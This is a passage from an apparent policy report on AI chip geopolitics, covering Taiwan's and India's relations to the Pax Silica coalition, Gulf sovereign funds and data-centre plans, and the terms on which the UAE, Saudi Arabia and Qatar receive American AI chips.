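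## Where do Taiwan and India stand?

Taiwan makes most of the chips that a democratic AI coalition would run on, and Freedom House rates it freer than the United States. Yet it has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, largely because none of the countries that had signed by June 2026 recognises it as a state. India, which Freedom House rates Partly Free, has signed both the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations. In January 2025 BIS had ranked Taiwan above India, placing it in tier 1 and India in tier 2.

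### What the coalition needs from Taiwan

Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking depends on which chips count as advanced. The most commonly quoted estimate is that its factories make about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, which carry out calculations. Including slightly older designs lowers the share to around 70 per cent, because South Korea makes more of those. The higher figure is probably closer for AI chips, since TSMC makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google.

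TSMC also does most of the packaging, the step that joins a finished chip to its memory. Its Arizona factory produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, but the wafers then still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

Taiwan's government wants the island to stay hard to replace. *Taiwan AI industry plan targets silicon photonics as new moat* (Chuang, 2026) describes a state programme for silicon photonics, which moves data between chips with light instead of electric current. Large AI clusters use a lot of power moving data, so a lead in this technology would be valuable even if other countries caught up in ordinary chipmaking.

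Taiwanese companies can buy AI chips without an American export licence under the rule of November 2026. They also needed no licence before the Diffusion Rule, which would have given them tier 1 access.

### A participant that does not sign

The State Department left Taiwan off the participant list it published just before the first Pax Silica summit, then named it as a guest contributor in a fact sheet. *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026* (Chen, Wu and Gorin) recounts that reporters asked why the leading supplier of AI chips was only a guest. Jacob Helberg replied that Taiwan had been "at the table" for the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors. According to the Taipei Times (2025), he said that Washington did not want to duplicate its existing talks with Taipei. Asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, he requested "a little bit of room" for sensitive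 bilateral conversations.

Those talks led to a joint statement endorsing the Pax Silica declaration, through which Taiwan accepted the declaration's principles without becoming a signatory. Representatives of the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, the two sides' de facto embassies, signed the statement on 27 January 2026 as Helberg and Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, watched.

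In *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, the consultant Rupert Hammond-Chambers thinks this arrangement is deliberate, because it puts Taiwan inside the trusted group without the political and legal steps of formal accession. He is less impressed by the rest of the January talks, which covered drones, undersea cables, minerals and satellites and produced a long agenda with few results. One item was a "non-red" drone supply chain, meaning one without China, that would involve mainly democratic countries. Neither of Pax Silica's own declarations includes a preference for democracies.

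Taiwan kept the same status at the second summit in June, to which it sent a deputy minister of digital affairs, Isabel Hou. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) lists Taiwan as a "non-signatory participant". Taiwan was not among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, but counting it alongside the members, as Bean does, is reasonable as a description of who takes part.

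### Why recognition stands in the way

China claims Taiwan and objects when other governments treat it as a country. To keep Taiwan out of United Nations bodies, China cites a 1971 UN resolution that gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. It has also pushed for Taiwan's exclusion from other organisations. About a dozen states, nearly all of them small, have formal relations with Taiwan. The United States does not, but it is Taiwan's most important backer and arms supplier (Blanchard, 2026).

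American policy allows cooperation with Taiwan but leaves its final status largely open. Under the traditional policy described in Brookings (2026), Washington opposes unilateral changes by either side, does not support Taiwan's independence, and takes no position on how the dispute should end, provided that it ends peacefully. The paper expresses doubt that the Trump administration accepts every part of this policy. In February 2025 the State Department removed the sentence about not supporting independence from its Taiwan fact sheet.

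Taiwan can join international bodies when the other members agree on how to describe it. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory and to APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, as Chinese Taipei. Pax Silica could admit Taiwan in a similar way, since its declaration creates no legal obligations. But joining on such terms does not end Taiwan's dispute with China over its status. China hosted the APEC leaders' summit in November 2026, and Taiwan's government asked Beijing for a written guarantee of equal treatment before President Lai Ching-te could say that Taiwan was taking part on an "equal basis", according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026).

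If Taiwan signed, the other members would risk losing exports to China. Lithuania's exports to China collapsed after the quarrel over the Taiwanese office in Lithuania, and Germany, South Korea and the Gulf states all sell a great deal to China. Taiwan's signature would not bring the members any more chips, because Taiwanese companies already supply them.

Taiwan also has less bargaining power than its importance suggests. It could threaten to withhold chips, but doing so would hurt Taiwan badly, because American customers account for most of TSMC's revenue and Taiwan relies on American weapons. The threat is therefore hard to believe. Taiwan's influence is visible in bilateral talks with Washington, where its officials have won concessions on chip tariffs but gave up a lot in return.

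### The 2026 trade and investment deal

Taiwan and the United States reached the deal in two stages. In a memorandum of 15 January 2026, Taiwanese technology companies agreed to invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI, according to a Commerce Department fact sheet that Thompson Hine (2026) summarises. That is more than a quarter of Taiwan's annual economic output. Taiwan's government also promised credit guarantees of the same size for further investment.

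In return, Washington offered to cap its tariff on most Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent, down from 20, according to Baker McKenzie. It also promised better terms under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. While a Taiwanese company is building an American chip factory, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties, and pays a reduced rate on anything above that, according to Supply Chain Dive. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity, so a company would have to keep building to keep the larger allowance.

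A broader trade agreement followed in February. According to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan agreed to cut or remove 99 per cent of its tariff barriers and planned to buy about $85 billion of American energy, aircraft and power equipment between 2025 and 2029. The American trade office carefully referred to "the Taiwan side" and to benefits for "both territories". Taiwan's government said it would submit the agreement to the legislature, where opposition parties hold a majority.

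On 20 February the Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs that President Trump had imposed in 2025, including the 15 per cent rate in the American offer to Taiwan. The chip allowance survived because it rests on a separate law, Section 232. Taiwan's investment pledge did not depend on the emergency tariffs either, so Taipei still has much the same obligations but gets less in return.

### The dispute over moving production

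The Commerce Department said it wanted a "massive reshoring" of the chip industry after what Fox Business' *US, Taiwan come to $250B 'America First' tariff deal over semiconductors* describes as decades of offshoring. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had suggested in 2025 that the United States should make half of the chips it needs. When the January deal was announced, he spoke of bringing 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Cheng Li-chiun, the vice-premier who led Taiwan's negotiators, said in February that this was impossible. She argued that nobody could simply move a dense network of suppliers and engineers built up over decades, and that the industry would keep expanding in Taiwan while it built abroad.

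The American argument is that a coalition intending to stay ahead of China should not leave its most important factories in Taiwan, about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast. A Chinese blockade or invasion could stop most of the world's AI chip production within days, and no ally could replace it for years.

Many Taiwanese see those factories as a "silicon shield". They think the United States has a strong reason to defend Taiwan as long as it cannot do without Taiwanese chips, and China has a reason not to risk destroying the factories. Moving production abroad would weaken the shield, so officials in Taipei have said that factories abroad must stay at least one generation behind those at home.

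How much Taiwan would lose depends on why the United States might defend it. The administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 made deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority. According to Hammond-Chambers, it gave two reasons, Taiwan's dominance in semiconductors and its position on major sea lanes. Factories in Arizona would weaken only the first. Taiwan's chip industry probably deters China less than it used to, since American export controls already stop TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese customers, so China has less to lose if production stops.

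Moving advanced chip production out of Taiwan will be slow. TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, using a process that its Taiwanese factories had already been running for about two years. Even on an optimistic schedule, a coalition would depend on Taiwan for the best chips for the rest of this decade.

### What tier 2 would have meant for India

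India has the largest electorate in the world, with about 970 million registered voters at its 2024 general election. Its ordinary allocation under the Diffusion Rule was roughly 50,000 H100s.

The Indian government complained about its placement but kept buying chips. On 30 January 2025, about two weeks after BIS published the rule, the electronics and information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a subsidised pool of some 18,700 AI processors for Indian researchers and start-ups. Even if all of them had been H100s, they would have used less than half of the allocation. In February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a plan for large American-built AI infrastructure in India. The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry body, expected the limits to have little effect in 2025 and 2026, but warned that from 2027 they could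 delay or shrink projects that needed hundreds of thousands of chips.

The association was right to distinguish between the two periods. Google plans a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, with about a gigawatt of power. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including servers, network and cooling, that would run about 700,000 H100s, or fourteen times India's ordinary allocation. Universal validated status would have exempted Google from the allocation, but would have let it place only 7 per cent of its computing power in India. To fill the site within that cap, Google would have needed the equivalent of ten million H100s worldwide, more than any company owned in January 2025. A site with newer chips, which do more calculations per watt, would have exceeded the limits by even more.

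C. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, writes that India's placement in tier 2 "obstructed" its ability to train large models. The rule would eventually have done so, but BIS withdrew it before companies had to comply. Mohan also credits the Trump administration with "effectively upgrading India" through closer cooperation. For chip access, that upgrade came when BIS withdrew the rule in May 2025, nine months before India joined any AI coalition.

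### From absence to accession

Neither India nor Brazil attended the December 2025 summit in Washington, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. India's relations with Washington were poor at the time. President Trump had imposed a 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods and another 25 per cent because India was buying Russian oil, and his claim to have ended the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 had annoyed New Delhi. Jairam Ramesh, a senior figure in Congress, the main opposition party, criticised the government over India's exclusion, which he blamed on the decline in relations between Trump and Modi, and said that membership would have been to India's advantage.

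The quarrel eased early in 2026. Trump announced that he would cut the general tariff to 18 per cent and drop the one imposed over India's purchases of Russian oil, because Modi had agreed to stop them (Roy, 2026, *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*). India signed the Pax Silica declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February, the day the US Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs.

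Both governments described the event in terms of freedom. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said the members of Pax Silica wanted technology to "empower free people and free markets". India's electronics and IT ministry spoke of "nations committed to freedom", in a statement quoted by Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI*. That phrase was at best an aspiration, since two autocracies, Qatar and the UAE, had signed the month before.

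The two countries also issued a bilateral statement, the AI Opportunity Partnership. In the text that Kerala Kaumudi published, they agree that AI should rest on "trusted collaboration, economic security, and free enterprise". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, welcomed the accession as a foundation for technological cooperation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-led Global Alliance Pax Silica on AI, Supply Chain*. Google stood to benefit because it was about to build in Visakhapatnam.

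### What India has gained

Neither declaration gives India a chip quota or promises it money. The San Francisco text, which India signed on 15 November, contains no Indian investment allocation, manufacturing contract or automatic access to controlled technology (Makhana Mornings, *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip*, 2026). Indian companies can buy AI chips without a licence, but they could do so before India signed, because BIS did not include India among the five countries it singled out for diversion risk in November 2026.

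Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (October 2026) counts more than $300 billion of commitments to Indian data centres over the previous year and projects that operating capacity will at least triple within three years. It attributes the boom mainly to a 20-year tax holiday and to concessions from Indian states on land, power and duties. Construction is also cheap, though a project can need 30 to 40 approvals and the grid cannot carry all of the country's solar power. Membership of Pax Silica may reassure investors, but it did not start the boom, since Google announced its hub in October 2025, before Pax Silica existed.

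Much of the new computing power will serve customers abroad. Rhodium finds that Indian users leave much of the existing capacity idle, even at subsidised prices. Fourteen companies have won bids to supply AI chips under the government's IndiaAI Mission, and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that they were likely to seek foreign customers. Spare capacity also appeals to Chinese developers, who cannot buy enough chips. Rhodium warned that they could rent it in India, and three weeks later BIS began requiring licences for large rentals of this sort.

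India did get one assurance about AI models. After Washington made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, Indian officials raised the danger of a "kill switch" at that month's Pax Silica summit. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes S. Krishnan, the civil servant who led the Indian delegation, as saying the Americans had mentioned that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He called this an understanding. It covers access that India already has, so Washington could still withhold a new model, and nothing in writing would stop it from cutting off an old one.

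### The case for India as a member

Mohan argues that India and the United States need each other. No other partner can match the United States in computing power, scientific research or the pace of private innovation, and the United States wants India's market, data and engineers. He cites the American chipmaker Micron, whose Indian engineers have contributed nearly 2,000 patents since 2019. Rhodium adds that no single Western economy matches China in both production capacity and market size, and that India has the largest untapped supply of both. Indian IT companies already install software for businesses around the world, so they could bring American AI to markets where American firms have little presence.

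India also has its own reasons to distrust China. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their Himalayan border in 2020, and India has since banned TikTok and hundreds of other Chinese apps. It did this without American pressure, which suggests its interest in reducing dependence on China would outlast any one agreement with Washington.

*How Pax Silica would help India take advantage of Gulf AI infrastructure*, published in the Indian magazine The Week before India joined, argued that the autocratic members were part of Pax Silica's appeal, because the UAE and Qatar would bring capital and energy and would need Indian engineers for their data centres. G42, an Emirati AI company, has agreed to install a supercomputer in India. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) presents this as a challenge to the big American firms. But the supercomputer will use chips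 from Cerebras, an American company, so it will not free India from dependence on American technology.

### Doubts about the fit

India has long followed a policy of "strategic autonomy", working with rival powers case by case and avoiding binding alliances. It buys weapons from Russia and belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes both Russia and China. Neither fact disqualified it from Pax Silica, which also includes the UAE, another BRICS member. Because the Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, India gave up very little autonomy by signing it.

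Rhodium thinks the data centres will be the bigger constraint. It argues that a country that hosts foreign chips, runs foreign models and sells both to foreign companies cannot stay neutral, whatever its diplomats say. But India's dependence on China makes it harder to align with the United States. *The import factor* (2026), in Business Standard's defence magazine, calls the Pax Silica pact a "new dilemma" for a country whose factories still rely on Chinese inputs such as rare-earth magnets. China can restrict those inputs at any time, and American partners cannot yet replace them.

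In *Build, Not Buy*, a commentary for Carnegie India, Konark Bhandari (2026) questions whether India should rely on partners at all. As access to the best models becomes a matter of geopolitics, he wants Indians to ask less about what they can build on other people's infrastructure and more about what the world needs from India. This is an argument for having bargaining power, as Taiwan does, and India could develop it inside Pax Silica. That would take many years, though, and Rhodium reports that Indian attempts to build leading models from scratch have already run into difficulty.

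India's democratic record has worsened since Americans first proposed a club of techno-democracies. When Cohen and Fontaine put India in their T-12 in October 2020, Freedom House still rated it Free. In March 2021, Freedom House lowered India to Partly Free, citing pressure on journalists and critics and the treatment of Muslims, and V-Dem reclassified the country as an electoral autocracy. Freedom House's score for India fell from 77 in its 2018 report to 62 in its 2026 report. The Indian government called the 2021 downgrade misleading and incorrect. Its defenders can also point to the 2024 election, when Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority and had to form a coalition, an unusual result in an autocracy.

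American officials have not raised these scores as an obstacle, at least in public, and Mohan says Washington is courting India as its "anchor democratic partner in Asia". A coalition that admitted only countries rated Free would exclude India's market and engineers. One that judged countries by their elections alone could probably include India, though V-Dem would dispute that India meets even that standard.

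## What do the Gulf monarchies offer, and what do they want in return?

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar offer American AI companies money, as well as land and electricity for very large data centres. Their rulers want an income that will outlast oil, computing power of their own, American protection, and enough freedom to keep dealing with China. Their money has already reached the largest American developers, but most of the data centres are still only planned.

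### The funds and their stakes

About a dozen state-owned funds in the Gulf manage between $4 trillion and $6 trillion, according to Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. MGX, the fund with the most prominent AI holdings, is one of the youngest. Mubadala, a $385 billion state fund, and the AI company G42 set it up in Abu Dhabi in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*).

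MGX backs three competing American developers. In the first five months of 2026, it joined a $20 billion funding round for xAI, co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI, and then joined Anthropic's next round, of $65 billion (Ya Libnan, *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever*, 2026). It bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November. An MGX spokesperson put the paper gain on the Anthropic stake at about $20 billion (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, 2026). MGX also owns part of Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and is a partner in Stargate, the $500 billion data centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Pension funds and other outside investors contributed to the $49 billion fund that MGX closed in June, so some of the money is not Emirati.

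Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) has about $925 billion. Its largest disclosed AI holding is its stake in SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026. The stake was worth $26.4 billion at the end of June, about 70 per cent of the PIF's listed American shares (CairoScene, *Saudi PIF Discloses $26.38 Billion Stake in SpaceX*, 2026). At home, the PIF launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. The state oil company Aramco has since taken 49 per cent of Humain and is investing about $2.6 billion in cash (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026).

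The Qatar Investment Authority added to its own Anthropic stake in the $65 billion round, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Two Gulf monarchies therefore own shares in a company whose chief executive proposed the entente of democracies. Biddle (2026) criticizes the company for this in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*.

American AI would probably survive without Gulf money. Gulf sovereign funds invested $53.9 billion worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost half of it in the United States, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). AI companies raised $416.6 billion over roughly the same months. Even if all the Gulf money invested in America had gone into AI, it would have made up less than 7 per cent of that total. Patterson still worries about losing it, because she sees no other sovereign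 investors of the same size ready to replace the Gulf funds. American technology companies would therefore have to borrow more, when their debts already make shareholders nervous.

### Promises and money spent

Gulf governments announce much larger sums than their funds invest. The UAE has promised to put $1.4 trillion into the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports a forecast that all the Gulf's sovereign funds together will invest $136 billion worldwide in 2026. The UAE can keep its promise only by counting much more than its funds' investments, such as private companies' projects and purchases of American goods.

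In October the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, wrote that the UAE's $1.4 trillion U.S. investment plan was ahead of its first-year targets. *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that he did not disclose the targets and that the projects he listed did not visibly add up to the "hundreds of billions" he claimed. *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that a month later, at a forum in New York, the UAE cited $1 trillion of investments in the United States. That figure probably includes assets that Emiratis have owned for years.

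The plans for data centres show a similar gap.

| Plan | Announced size | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati investment in the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | "Hundreds of billions", not itemised |
| AI campus in Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts | First 500 megawatts due by the end of 2026 |
| Humain's data centres | 3 gigawatts by 2030 | Programme with Nvidia for up to 84 megawatts |
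| Humain's purchases of Nvidia chips | 600,000 | About 27,000 in the same programme |

The Humain figures in the last column come from *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). The Nvidia programme covers less than 5 per cent of the chips Humain said it would buy, and most of its deployment will not begin until mid-2027. Humain has other projects, including a 500-megawatt data centre announced with xAI, but it would have to build very fast to reach 3 gigawatts by 2030.

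### Does American AI need Gulf power?

Supporters of the Gulf deals often say that the United States is running out of electricity for AI while the Gulf has plenty. The Gulf's low power prices are a weaker argument for the deals than its ample supply. American industrial customers paid an average of about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration, while Saudi Arabia's standard industrial tariff has been 18 halalas, or 4.8 cents. These prices are only a rough guide because large data centres negotiate their own contracts, and the Saudi price is low partly because the state sells fuel to power stations below export prices.

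An H100 and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, or about 12,300 kilowatt-hours in a year of constant use. That electricity costs about $980 at the American price and $590 at the Saudi price. The saving over five years is roughly $2,000, while the chip alone costs $25,000 or more. Cooling takes more power in the Gulf's summer heat, which would reduce the saving. No company would move a cluster across the world, into a region at war, to save that much.

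Speed matters more, because an idle chip loses value every month. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which supplies power to northern Virginia's data centres, warned developers that large new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a first phase of 1 gigawatt when the two presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025. If half of that comes online by the end of 2026, as the Emirati embassy has projected, it will have taken about 19 months from the unveiling.

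But American developers do not have to wait for the grid. In 2024 xAI got its first cluster in Memphis running in about four months with the help of on-site gas turbines. Others have copied the method, although turbine makers now have long backlogs. Saudi Arabia has connection problems of its own. In November Humain signed two loans worth up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The larger loan pays for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt, and the smaller one for chips that would use about 25 megawatts. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) concludes that the kingdom lacks power connections that arrive on time.

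The UAE does not have 5 gigawatts to spare either. A campus of that size running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the output of the Barakah nuclear plant, which supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity. The UAE will have to build new power stations, as the United States would. One Emirati project combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with a huge battery to deliver a single gigawatt around the clock, at a cost of about $6 billion.

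The Emirati and Saudi plans add up to 8 gigawatts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that American data centres would need between 74 and 132 gigawatts by 2028. Morgan Stanley, a bank that helps finance data centres, expects a shortfall of 32 gigawatts that year, EconoTimes reports. The Gulf sites could cover at most a quarter of that shortfall, and not by 2028. The UAE has also promised to support American data centres at least as large as those it hosts, and these would need power in the United States.

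Gulf power is useful, especially to a company that wants a large site soon or has customers in the Middle East and South Asia, but American AI probably does not depend on it.

### What the rulers want

**The Gulf monarchies want income after oil.** According to Patterson, energy sales have long provided between half and nearly nine-tenths of Gulf governments' revenue. Each collapse in the oil price has disrupted their plans. Shares in AI companies make money for different reasons than oil does, but they can also fall, and MGX's $20 billion gain is still unrealized.

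The Gulf monarchies want computing under their own control. The Emirati president wants AI agents to run half of federal government operations within two years, according to *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026). A government that relies on AI that heavily has a strong reason to want the machines on its own soil, particularly after Washington made Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026. Local machines solve only part of the problem, because the chips are still American and G42 lets American partners monitor them continuously. Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, presents this monitoring as an advantage.

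**Security ties.** None of the three states has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, so they have looked for substitutes. In October 2025, after an Israeli air strike on Doha, President Trump signed an executive order that promised to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. A later president can cancel the order. Billions of dollars' worth of American data centres in the Gulf would be harder to abandon, though nobody knows whether the United States would fight to defend them.

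**Room to deal with China.** China buys more Gulf oil than any other country. Unlike their neighbours, the PIF and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the region's largest fund, prefer China and other emerging markets to the United States, according to The National (2026). Saudi Arabia took its LEAP technology conference to Hong Kong in 2026 (Hancock 2026, *Saudi fires up Gulf AI race with $15bn tech deals at LEAP*). MGX is also investing outside the United States, with plans for up to 3 gigawatts of computing in France alongside the French developer Mistral. The UAE's investments are less exclusive than Almheiri's description of the country as "all in on the United States" in AI.

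### The G42 bargain

G42's experience in 2023 and 2024 showed what the American government would ask of a Gulf company. G42 had Huawei equipment in its data centres and had worked with the Chinese genomics company BGI on Covid testing. Its investment arm held shares in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. American officials feared that advanced technology sold to G42 would end up in China. In January 2024 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on the company. G42 denied the committee's allegations.

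By then G42 had started to move away from China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. Two months later the company said it had sold its Chinese holdings. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund that had made those investments, so the ruling family may have kept some of the holdings G42 sold.

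Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, in return for a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an "intergovernmental assurance agreement", a set of binding security terms worked out with the American and Emirati governments. G42 accepted limits on Chinese equipment, on who could use the technology and on passing it to others. Smith said that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke the terms. Much of the enforcement was therefore left to Microsoft, which had just bought part of G42 and hoped to sell cloud services through it. In July 2024 two Republican committee chairmen asked for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties before the partnership went further.

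The bargain worked for both companies. Microsoft later disclosed that licences from the Biden administration had let it install the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. Others took note, and in May 2024 the head of Alat, a technology manufacturer owned by the PIF, said the company would drop its Chinese partners if Washington asked.

But G42's promises bound only G42. Emirati phone companies built much of their 5G networks with Huawei equipment and kept using it. This suited the rulers, who could separate one company from China to satisfy the Americans and keep their other business with China.

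### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran struck back at its Arab neighbours, hitting data centres among other targets, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Oil rose from about $73 a barrel before the war to around $95 in late November, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf's Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*. A high price helps only producers that can export their oil. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some of theirs through pipelines that bypass the strait, but Qatar ships its gas through the strait.

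The war hurt budgets across the region. Patterson describes wider deficits in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain and a smaller surplus in the UAE, and cites an estimate that repairs to energy infrastructure alone will cost more than $25 billion. Times Kuwait reports that the World Bank cut its forecast for regional growth in 2026 to 1.3 per cent, from 4.4 per cent the year before.

Many observers, including Patterson and the German broadcaster DW, expected Gulf states to invest less abroad as a result. So far the funds have done the opposite, and Martin reports that 2026 is on course to be their second-busiest year on record. One reason is that they invest savings built up over decades, which a bad budget year does not immediately reduce. *No slowdown in Gulf sovereign investments amid Iran war*, published by the promotional site Invest with Abu Dhabi, reports that only Qatar's fund slowed down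 in the first months of the war. *Qatar's wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue* (Warner and Martin, 2026) found that by October Qatar's fund too was still spending while the war cut into state revenue.

Saudi Arabia is the most likely to pull back from investing abroad. In April its sovereign wealth fund, the PIF, said it would reduce the foreign share of its investments from 30 to 20 per cent. On a portfolio of $925 billion, that is more than $90 billion. *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, dates the shift to before the war, when the kingdom was already rethinking expensive projects such as the new city of Neom. The war gives it more to pay for at home, including ports and defence.

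The war has also made the monarchies more dependent on Washington, which helped start it. They rely on American-made interceptors to shoot down Iranian missiles. In the spring, some Gulf governments were reportedly discussing emergency supplies of dollars with the US Treasury, a year after promising to invest trillions of dollars in America. In October, Al Otaiba called the partnership "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*). China is offering the Gulf cheaper AI technology, but it has no comparable air defences or bases there. That probably makes it harder for Gulf rulers to refuse when American officials ask them to drop another Chinese supplier.

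## On what terms have the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar been given American AI chips?

The UAE has much better terms than Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Since July 2026, Emirati government agencies, two Emirati companies and eight American ones have been able to bring AI chips into the country without an export licence. Saudi companies still need licences, and in November 2025 the state-backed company Humain got one for up to 35,000 chips. Qatari companies need licences too, and that month's approvals included none of them.

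The UAE promised to pay for data centres in the United States and agreed that American companies would run most of the new ones in Abu Dhabi. BIS also credited the country with helping in the war with Iran.

### The agreement of May 2025

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The campus is meant to cover 10 square miles and use 5 gigawatts of power. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that it could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The National (2025) quoted him as saying the campus was bigger than any other major AI project announced by then.

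Under the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, the agreement behind the campus, G42 builds the data centres and American companies operate them. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the agreement reserves the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. The UAE is therefore mainly a host, which gets the investment and nearby computing power but has to buy most of that power from American firms.

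A week later a group of companies announced the first project on the site, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. According to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, its best at the time. The research group Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them (*OpenAI Stargate UAE*). If so, even the chips that count as Emirati will be used mostly by an American company.

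OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, presents the project as the start of a programme to help governments build their own AI capacity. OpenAI called the programme "rooted in democratic values" and hoped it would lead to a "democratically powered AI network". The programme's first partner, the UAE, is a hereditary monarchy that bans political parties. The announcement mentions Emirati investment in American data centres and nationwide access to ChatGPT in the UAE, but no political condition.

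### What the UAE promised to build in America

Under the agreement, the UAE has to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

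An earlier draft would have required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built at home, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters (Malay Mail, 2025). The final wording is less strict and lets the UAE count projects that it only helps to finance. The White House did not say whether existing investments, such as MGX's share in the American Stargate venture, would count.

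It also did not specify how to count a partial investment. If an Emirati fund paid a tenth of the cost of a 5-gigawatt site in Texas, the UAE could claim to have matched either 5 gigawatts or half a gigawatt. Under the first reading, the UAE could meet the commitment for a fraction of the cost of its own campus.

### The reported 500,000 chips a year

The official announcements in May 2025 did not say how many chips the UAE would get. The best-known figure comes from people who described an unfinished draft to reporters. They said the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and the rest would go to American companies with data centres in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle.

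Five years of shipments at that rate would total 2.5 million chips, the number Heim thought the campus could support.

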